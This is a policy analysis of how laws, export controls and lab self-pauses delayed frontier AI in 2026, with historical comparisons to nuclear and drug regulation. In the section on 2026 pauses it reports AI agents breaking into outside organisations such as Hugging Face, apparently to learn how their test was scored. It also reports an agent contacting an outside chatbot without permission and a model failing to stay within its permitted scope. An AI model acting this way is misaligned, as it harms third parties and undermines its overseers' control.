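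By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, whether they had any effects in the EU, what the companies had changed since and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers such as Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. By early December, the Commission had not publicly taken any of those steps against a frontier model.

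One new part of the Act does keep products off the market. Since 2 December, it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). A lab can comply by blocking such requests, so the ban is unlikely to delay a general-purpose model for long.

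### Models that reached Europe late

Several well-known AI products arrived late in Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until 13 July. DW's *Apple delays release of new AI features in Europe* (2024) reports that in June 2024 Apple postponed new AI features for EU users and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology platforms. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked delays at Apple to the Digital Markets Act, at OpenAI to the AI Act and at Meta to the GDPR.

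The most systematic count of such delays is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% came to the EU later than to the US or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
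| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta only | about 26% | about 15% |
| Delay to a model that led the Epoch Capabilities Index | 71 days for one model's web app | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The 71-day delay, the worst case at the frontier, affected only the web app for Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model in early 2024. European developers could build software with the model from the first day. Delays have become rarer, which GovAI suggests is because labs have gained more legal staff and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators have clarified how privacy law applies to language models.

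GovAI counted 68 delayed or withheld releases across the EU and the UK, and attributed 56 mainly to regulation. In nine cases the main reason was something else, such as a shortage of compute or poor support for local languages. Privacy law, especially its rules on training with personal data, was the most important legal obstacle, and it affected images, audio and video more than text. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act or any other law had delayed a release.

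The comparison with the UK supports this emphasis on privacy law and shows that enforcement matters too. Britain kept the GDPR almost unchanged when it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to say how the rules applied to language models. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, said policymakers should consider delayed access when designing AI rules (Markeviciute, 2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

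The attributions are tentative because GovAI relied on public sources, and companies have reasons to blame regulators. A company may blame the law for a delay when its product isn't ready. The Centre for Future Generations also notes that large technology companies have repeatedly threatened to withdraw services from whole regions as a bargaining tactic. The count could also miss some real cases, because a lab may not mention a legal problem at all.

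GovAI's data also end before the Commission could fine anyone under the AI Act, and cover only ten months of the duties on general-purpose models. Taylor Wessing's example involving OpenAI suggests that the Act has contributed to at least one delay, but the example predates those duties. Nearly all of the delay measured in Europe so far is due to privacy law, and all of it is delay in releasing models that the labs had already built and were selling in America.

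### Registration in China

In China, a company needs government clearance before offering a generative AI service to the public. *EADC* (2026), which tests how well language models comply with Chinese and European law, lists algorithm filing, content labelling and security assessment among the requirements. The main rules took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that can influence public opinion, which in practice includes any popular chatbot.

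A company first assesses its own model. Under a technical standard from 2024, it must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. A second bank contains questions the model should refuse to answer, such as requests for banned political content, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The company submits the results to the cyberspace office of its province, which can run its own tests before passing the file to the national Cyberspace Administration.

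The Cyberspace Administration publishes lists of the services it has cleared, with the dates it cleared them but not the dates companies applied, so outsiders can't calculate an average approval time. The first approvals give a rough idea of the possible delay. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and gave invited users access, but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, five and a half months later. Baidu probably spent some of that time improving the product and finding enough chips to serve everyone, so five and a half months is better read as an upper limit on the delay due to regulation.

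Baidu kept developing the model while it waited. In June 2023 it announced a stronger version, Ernie 3.5, two months before the public could freely use the chatbot. The rules exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China, so they directly affect release rather than capability. They could still slow research a little by taking up engineers' time.

### Chip export controls

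The US began restricting sales of advanced chips and chip-design tools to China in 2022. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes a more ambitious rule from January 2025 that divided countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy freely, most countries had quotas, and adversaries including China could buy almost no advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, but kept restrictions on China.

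The controls on which chips Chinese labs can buy have changed often, sometimes tightening and sometimes loosening. They originally barred chips above a certain performance, so Nvidia made slower versions that it could still sell in China, including the H800. The Commerce Department banned those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another, the H20. The government blocked the H20 in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In December 2025 Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for a quarter of the revenue.

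Chinese developers have said that the shortage holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek's December 2025 report on its V3.2 model said that the model had less world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The report is probably more credible than a complaint about the controls, which could be an attempt to get them lifted, because a company has little reason to advertise a weakness in its own product.

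Measures of the gap between Chinese and American models vary. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The AI Futures Project more recently estimated the US lead at four to eight months. Users notice a smaller difference. *Artificial Intelligence Monitor* (2026), citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the top American model was only 2.7% ahead on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

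That percentage is misleading because Arena's scale has no natural zero, so the difference in points is more informative. The newsletter lists Anthropic at 1,503 and Alibaba, the best Chinese lab, at 1,449. Under the standard rating formula, a 54-point gap means people would prefer Anthropic's answer about 58% of the time. Most users would hardly notice that, but everyday questions are a poor test of the abilities that separate frontier models, such as carrying out long research tasks.

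Figures given earlier allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap the controls explain. Bogaart and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI compute at about seven times China's. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a lab with a seventh of the compute and equally good algorithms would have a time horizon about 2.4 times shorter. At their doubling time of seven months, this is a lag of about nine months. That is close to the measured gap, although the calculation assumes that individual labs differ in compute as much as the two countries do.

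The controls are only one reason for China's lack of compute, because American companies also have more money to spend on data centres. If China would have had twice as much compute without the controls, then by the same calculation they set Chinese labs back by about three months. With four times as much, the delay would be about six months. It would be longer if Chinese labs couldn't copy foreign algorithms, because they would also need more chips to invent their own.

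Opponents of the controls argue that the shortage made Chinese engineers better. DeepSeek trained V3, the model behind its breakthrough in early 2025, on about 2,000 H800s and rewrote low-level software to get around the slower connections between them. The run took under three million chip-hours, far less than people expected for a model that good. But DeepSeek bought those chips while they were legal, so V3 does not show that a lab can keep up under a strict embargo. DeepSeek also published its methods, and an American lab that uses them on far more chips may gain more than DeepSeek did.

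Smuggling has also weakened the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024. The effect is hard to judge from so wide a range, since the low end would hardly matter and the high end could have supplied several frontier training runs. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, which Commerce tried to restrict in November 2026 with its rule on remote access.

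Caputo doubts that chip export controls still suit the technology, because they were designed when progress came mainly from larger pretraining runs. But newer methods also use a lot of chips, and so does serving millions of customers. A lab with few chips may be able to train a good model but struggle to run enough copies for its users and its own research.

On this evidence, the controls have probably slowed Chinese labs by some months, and would have slowed them more if the government had enforced them consistently. No other rule in this group has much evidence of delaying capabilities inside labs. The controls haven't delayed the frontier, because American labs reached each level first anyway. They may even have helped American labs slightly. Chip factories have been running near their limits, so chips that Nvidia can't sell in China are available to buyers elsewhere.

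### State laws and the time it takes to make a rule

American labs face few federal rules, but several states have passed their own. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of their own models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

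New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar duties but gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred labs from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This ban was the part most likely to delay a release, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

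Since January 2026, Illinois's Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and required them to tell workers when they use AI for decisions such as hiring. Illinois can penalise employers that break these rules, but the rules restrict AI labs' customers rather than the labs' training runs. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares several state bills with the EU's Act, describes a broad consensus emerging among governments, although they disagree about definitions and which companies to cover.

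The California and New York laws give neither state the power to approve a model or stop a training run. The fines are also small, since a lab with $10 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in less than an hour. Damage to its reputation, or a lawsuit that used its broken promises as evidence, would cost it far more. But SB 53 makes a lab's published safety framework enforceable, so a lab that has promised to finish certain tests before a release can no longer quietly skip them. It can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

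There is no public example of a lab moving a training run or a release because of a state law. Such a delay would be hard to detect because labs tend to release a model across the whole country at once, leaving no similar group of American customers with earlier access for comparison. GovAI's method can't detect it either, since it uses the American release date as its baseline. If SB 53 held every release back by a week, the measured gap between America and Europe would stay the same.

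Timing may limit these laws as much as their weak penalties do. The table shows how long several rules took to become binding.

| Rule | Starting point | Binding from | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order on ChatGPT | Data leak, March 2023 | March 2023 | 11 days |
| China's rules on generative AI | First draft, April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
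| New York's RAISE Act | Bill introduced, March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Fines for general-purpose models under the EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years and 3 months |

Italy was fastest because it used a power it already had. The US also used existing powers for its first chip controls, which took effect within weeks of their publication in October 2022, and for the Fable 5 directive. New laws take longer because legislatures have to agree on the power itself, and companies then get time to prepare. Governments can also delay a law's requirements after passing it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring until December 2027, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, according to Legal 500.

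At 14 points a year, the frontier score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 26 points during the 22 months that New York needed. That is more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so a rule written around today's models will probably apply to very different ones. Acting faster is also risky. The Centre for Future Generations thinks even the slow AI Act may have been premature, because it could commit institutions to an approach that doesn't fit how AI develops. A law that gives a regulator broad powers and leaves the thresholds to be set later would avoid some of the delay, but labs would know less about what they must do before a release.

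## Pauses that labs imposed on themselves in 2026

Several labs paused work in 2026, often after their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. No law or official order required any of these pauses, and the labs decided what to stop and when to start again. A lab can stop a training run on the day it finds a problem, while a legislature can take years to write a rule. Most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the labs themselves.

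### What stopped and for how long

OpenAI stopped the widest range of work. On 7 August it paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, because it could not rule out that the model's hacking abilities had reached the level OpenAI's safety policy calls "critical". On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that the company had moved resources to safety.

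On 20 September an agent in training contacted an outside chatbot without permission, and OpenAI stopped that training run. Within days it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (September 2026) attributed this wider pause to the agent in training, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. The wider pause reportedly lasted 11 days. *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November, mentions that the pause hurt OpenAI competitively but does not give its length.

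Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities in the summer of 2026. For several weeks it also stopped using some of the riskier simulated tasks its models practise on, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In November it announced that it was delaying its next pretraining run and pausing general releases of new frontier models.

| Lab and date | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Length | Official role |
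|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Concern about hacking | General release of Mythos | Use by selected partners | About 4 months | The White House asked the company not to widen access |
| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra's possible hacking abilities | Internal Astra work without stricter controls | Astra work that met the controls | Not public | None known |
| OpenAI, August | The Hugging Face breach | Some reinforcement learning, and the largest planned run | Work outside these categories | 2 weeks; the largest run until 28 August | None known |
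| Anthropic, summer | Claude's breaches of three organisations | Outside hacking tests and riskier training tasks | Other training | Several weeks | None known |
| Meta, by mid-September | Safety and security concerns | Launch of a Muse model | Not public | Not public | None known |
| OpenAI, late September | Unauthorised actions by agents | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Reportedly 11 days | None known |
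| OpenAI, 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its permitted scope | The model's planned October release | Work on a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra | Successor came out within about 2 months | None known |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of the next model | Small-scale research | At least 6 weeks | None known |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Weaknesses in detecting misuse | General release of new frontier models | Sale of existing models | Open-ended | None known |

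The longest pause with a known end was a delay in releasing Mythos. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei later said the delay had probably lost Anthropic much of a lead of several months. The pauses in training were shorter, and some covered only one kind of training.

Not every incident led to a known pause. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google then released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a critical commentary. A lab that pauses can't count on its rivals to pause too, even if they have had similar accidents.

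### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's August pause followed the best-documented incident of the year. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of the AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. No regulator is known to have helped with the discovery.

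OpenAI then contained the agents and later paused some of its training. No agency ordered it to, but Commerce had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 a month earlier, so OpenAI had some reason to act before officials did. It also voluntarily added new safeguards, including the tighter controls on Astra, and Axios reported in August that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

On 26 August, OpenAI published its account of the breach, along with separate reports by two private organisations, METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control). OpenAI restarted its largest run two days later, leaving others almost no time to read the reports and object.

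The Senate became involved only after the restart, when Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). At the end of that month, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed a wider investigation of AI labs. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the breach can't have prompted it. By late November, the European Commission had also asked questions about the labs' incidents. None of these inquiries appears to have delayed a training run, although they may make labs more careful by raising the expected consequences of the next incident.

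A regulator with binding powers could have made the most difference at the restart, by requiring someone outside OpenAI to approve it. The new safeguards were evidently incomplete, because the agent incident of 20 September happened just over three weeks after the restart. An advisory body might have helped before the breach. If Google noticed its own incident in May and had reported it to such a body, a warning from that body could have led OpenAI to check its tests before July.

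How much the hold delayed capabilities depends mostly on the largest run, whose original start date OpenAI hasn't published. The hold delayed that run by 39 days if the company had meant to start it on the day it traced the breach, but hardly delayed it if the plan was already to start in late August. The other reinforcement learning lost two weeks. A plausible guess for OpenAI's overall delay is one to three weeks. The frontier as a whole was probably delayed less, because rival labs kept working.

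### Anthropic's delayed training run

In November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of its next pretraining run from that month to January. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that the delay was mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's denial that any incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work isn't good enough by January.

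Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued. It also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and the teams that run finished models, and was moving over 100 more. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model. This delay could slow research more directly than a pause in public releases, but its length isn't public.

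Some readers doubted that the delay was real. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will be able to check when training starts. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining its latest models and moved on to later training, as it would have anyway. The dates fit this suspicion, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October.

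The best evidence that Anthropic did move the date is its stock-market filing of 26 October. Tech Trenches reports that the company had already told investors it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. Anthropic listed the decision among the risks to its business. A false statement in such a document can lead to lawsuits, so the company is unlikely to have invented the delay, but the filing doesn't show how much research the delay held up.

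### Why paused days don't add up

OpenAI's two-week halt and its reported 11-day pause total 25 days. If all frontier progress had stopped for that long, the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have been about one point below its trend. The actual effect was probably smaller, because researchers can plan experiments, repair code and study earlier results while a run is on hold. A pause may also cause no delay if the lab was already waiting for something else, such as chips or a better dataset.

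New chips also kept arriving. Gan's figures suggest that Anthropic's compute recently doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows by about 17% in six weeks. A training run that would have taken 90 days in November could take about 77 days in January with the same share of the larger total. The model would then arrive about four weeks late instead of six. Anthropic might instead use the extra compute to train a larger model, which would be six weeks late but more capable.

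Some of the changes could keep slowing progress after training resumes. If the staff transfers slowed Anthropic's capability research by 5% for a year, Anthropic would lose about 18 days of progress, more than OpenAI could have lost in its two-week halt. Anthropic also now trains and runs its most sensitive models only on computers with tightly restricted access, according to Mynavi News. This may slow its researchers down. But some safety work also improves models. A company that revises its training tasks and data to improve alignment may find mistakes that were also holding back capabilities.

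A commenter under StanislavKrym's post guesses that safety problems slowed OpenAI by about six weeks this autumn. This is possible, but he gives no calculation, and six weeks is 17 days longer than the two halts together. Two to four weeks fits the known dates better. For Anthropic, the new pretraining run may cause a delay of three to six weeks, and the transfers could add to it. These estimates are rough because neither lab has published how much work it lost.

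### Six weeks at twice the pace

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead. The delay is modest, though, compared with Anthropic's own recent progress.

METR staff worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which measured progress mainly with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research, but was very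 unsure of that share.

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic makes about 11 weeks' worth of its former progress in six weeks, so a complete six-week halt would lose more progress than it would have a year earlier. But a lab that worked at the new pace for the other 46 weeks would still make almost 1.7 times as much progress over the year as it used to. The summer halts fell within the period that METR measured, so they didn't prevent the acceleration, although progress might have been even faster without them.

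The estimate could easily be too high. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different methods and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes models from all developers. At 1.4, a year with a six-week halt would bring about 1.2 years of progress at the earlier rate. METR also warned that its measure favours tasks with easily checked answers and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. But AI might automate more of the research and speed it up further. In informal polls, staff using Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, though METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

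Outsiders can't check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would hurt the company commercially and show other labs how to go faster. The concern is reasonable because rivals would read the report. A government examiner with a legal right of access could give officials the full evidence without making it public, which would help if they ever had to decide whether a pause was long enough.

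### Fourteen days or ninety

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use the model to make future models more capable, though they may use it for safety and security research. Amodei presented this as an experiment and a first step towards limiting recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without human involvement. The wait gives people time to study a model before researchers use it to help create the next one. This policy is a mild form of the model-age rule that the AI Futures Project proposed.

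Amodei recommends a compulsory industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. That is four to six times as long as the wait Anthropic chose for itself.

In Gan's model, a 14-day wait throughout an 18-month takeoff would delay its end by about three weeks, a 60-day wait by about 2.6 months, and a 90-day wait by about 3.5 months. These rough estimates come from solving Gan's equation with his baseline figures and assuming that a lab's models improve continuously. The delay is longer than the wait because delaying one model also delays the models after it.

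The difference helps to explain why Anthropic chose the shorter wait. If labs are rarely more than a few months apart, a lab that waited 90 days alone could lose its whole lead, but it would probably keep most of it if it waited only 14. Anthropic may also want to test the procedure before it accepts a longer wait, and Amodei said the company might add days over time. The gap suggests that even a cautious lab will accept little delay without a rule that binds its competitors, but it does not prove bad faith.

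Critics found the offer far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once full self-improvement begins, so waits of 14 days each would add up to only 12 weeks. Even that overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

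Enforcement may be as much of a problem as length. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides for itself which projects count as safety research and which as capability research. Evaluators inside the company could check these decisions if it gave them enough access. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says he thinks labs are already giving evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

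Amodei hopes that good practices will spread as labs compete for staff and customers. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then often take more interest in those practices. Soon after Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, OpenAI promised the same. But this is weak evidence that rivals would copy the delay, because admitting an evaluator costs a lab much less than releasing a model late.

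### The labs' requests for law

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September that labs must slow capability gains so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He accepts that labs can't fully regulate themselves and asks for government involvement. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation the same month. The employees who signed the July letter also wanted the government to help develop tools for pacing, rather than leave their employers to slow down one at a time.

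Amodei's second essay, in November, outlined what a law should contain. Mynavi News summarises its five principles, which would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they deploy it internally, as well as before release. They also disclose serious incidents.
- A government agency or licensed outside organisation tests and audits models, and the authorities can stop training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
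- Independent evaluators work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee.
- Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.
- The authorities can block models that reach set levels of capability without matching safety and security.

These powers would affect earlier stages of development than almost any existing American or European rule. Amodei's law could stop a training run, so it would be much more likely than the Fable 5 order to delay capabilities, depending on how often officials used it.

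Altman and Brockman's November essay is less specific. They propose a starting point for shared safety standards and want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they also consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Kanchwala reports in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* that Altman backed safety evaluations and independent auditors in September, while saying that pacing didn't mean stopping. A law based only on standards like these might delay AI very little if every lab could meet them on schedule.

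Opponents suspect the labs of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its own rules to its advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that leading labs can afford large legal teams and would use the rules to keep out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also asks who would restrain officials who can shut down a model. Tech Trenches adds that AI companies have been calling their products dangerous and asking for regulation since 2019.

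Amodei's proposal addresses some of these concerns. The law would apply only at or near the frontier, so it would not cover a start-up that builds products on another company's model. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits just because they obeyed the rules. A company that mainly wanted protection from competitors and courts would probably ask for the opposite. The government has already withdrawn a model without any published criteria for doing so, so a law with clear procedures could restrain officials more than the present arrangement does.

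The charge of regulatory capture still has some merit. A lab that has nearly caught up with the leaders would have to pay for audits and meet the same safety standards with less revenue. A waiting period for everyone could also preserve the labs' current ranking, which benefits whoever is ahead. Suspicion of capture is a good reason to let someone other than the labs choose the length of the wait, but it doesn't show that a wait would fail to slow them.

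Others object that the labs are asking for too little. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei rejects a halt as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such AI first. Zvi would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, which would show whether he objects to any pause or only to one that leaves some of them out.

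The US government could also help labs slow down without forcing them to. Competitors that agree to delay their products risk breaking antitrust law, so Constantin reports that in September Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks or grant a narrow exemption. An exemption would let two labs that both wanted to wait longer promise each other to do so, although either could still break the promise.

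## Regulation of earlier technologies

Nobody can yet measure how much a law like the one Amodei proposes would slow AI. Regulators have overseen older technologies for long enough that economists can estimate the delays, though they still disagree about how much of the delay the regulators caused. These regulators' powers ranged from withholding licences to publishing non-binding reports.

### Nuclear plants and Three Mile Island

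In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Very little radiation escaped. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, nevertheless stopped issuing licences and wrote hundreds of new requirements, as Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* recounts. The requirements applied to running and half-built plants as well as new ones. The NRC issued its next full-power licence in August 1980.

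The most widely used cost data come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in several countries. American reactors that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and later finished had median costs 2.8 times as high as earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. The slowest took roughly 13 to 17 years, according to *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

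The NRC's licensing halt lasted about 17 months, so it can explain only a small part of a seven-year delay. Roger Pielke, who wrote the essay, thinks the best-documented cause is that the NRC applied new safety rules to plants already under construction. Builders had to redesign and replace finished work.

However, the comparison probably exaggerates the accident's effect. Utilities finished the quicker projects from the early 1970s before March 1979, so the plants still under construction were the slow ones, which would have looked worse even without an accident. Costs were also already rising. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* notes that reactors that utilities began after 1967 and finished before the accident became 190% more expensive over that period.

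Ted Nordhaus, who co-wrote the 2016 study and the Breakthrough Institute's essay, also attributes part of the earlier rise to regulation. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that reactor licensing had to comply fully with a new environmental law. Licensing stopped for about two years while officials rewrote their rules. Reactors completed under the new rules took more than two years longer and cost about 25% more. But that is a small part of the 190% rise, and Nordhaus accepts that inflation in wages and materials and a lack of standard designs also contributed.

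Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that 72% of the increase in a standard plant's cost between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. They studied the containment building in more detail. About 30% of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 came from safety staff and inspectors interrupting the work, and another 30% from research and design changes, some of which were also meant to improve safety. The remaining 40% or so came from other losses of productivity, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

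The 30% figure is the most direct estimate of regulation's share, but it applies to a structure that accounted for only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost. It also leaves out any effect safety rules had through the design. The true share for a whole plant could be much higher, though it is hard to believe it was close to 100%. McMahon's *3 Reasons Nuclear Power Plants Are More Expensive in the West* describes a study in which MIT researchers blame project design and construction management more than regulation. Many utilities were also in less of a hurry by the late 1970s, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing was expensive.

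Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, object that the original study used "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. If a utility spends evenly throughout construction and pays 8% interest, interest adds about 28% to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build and about 76% to the cost of one that takes thirteen. A delay can therefore make a plant uneconomic even if the builders never have to redo any work.

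### Drug approval after 1962

Congress tightened American drug regulation in 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in Europe. Existing law had largely prevented the same harm in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved the drug. Its maker had, however, given it to some American doctors for trials. The new law, the Kefauver-Harris amendments, required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also gave the FDA control over trials in people and ended automatic approval when officials missed a deadline.

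Companies introduced an average of 41.5 entirely new drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the drop was due to the 1962 amendments to US drug law, Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used data from the years before them to build a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole drop to the amendments. He estimated that they hurt patients as much as a 5 to 10% tax on drugs would have, although this calculation left out their effects on safety.

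His model accounted only for demand. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas point out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that his estimate would also have included the effects of anything else that changed after 1962. Chemists might have used up the easiest discoveries in the 1950s, or thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law. Better safety tests, which companies would have wanted anyway, also made development more expensive.

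Grabowski and colleagues used Britain as a comparison, measuring how many new drugs each country's industry discovered for the money it spent. British companies worked with the same science and faced the same scare, but until 1971 their government did not require formal proof that a drug worked.

| Period | US: new drugs per $10 million of research (1963 dollars) | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
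| 1962–66 | 0.54 | 2.3 |
| 1966–70 | 0.39 | 1.4 |
| 1970–74 | 0.29 | 0.61 |

By the late 1960s, the productivity of drug research had fallen to about a sixth of its earlier level in the US and about a third in Britain. Much of the US decline therefore had causes other than American law, contrary to Peltzman's conclusion. After allowing for the British trend, Grabowski and colleagues found that the amendments had multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3 over the first decade, accounting for over a third of the total increase. They consider this a cautious estimate because British companies also wanted to sell in America and so bore some of the cost of its rules.

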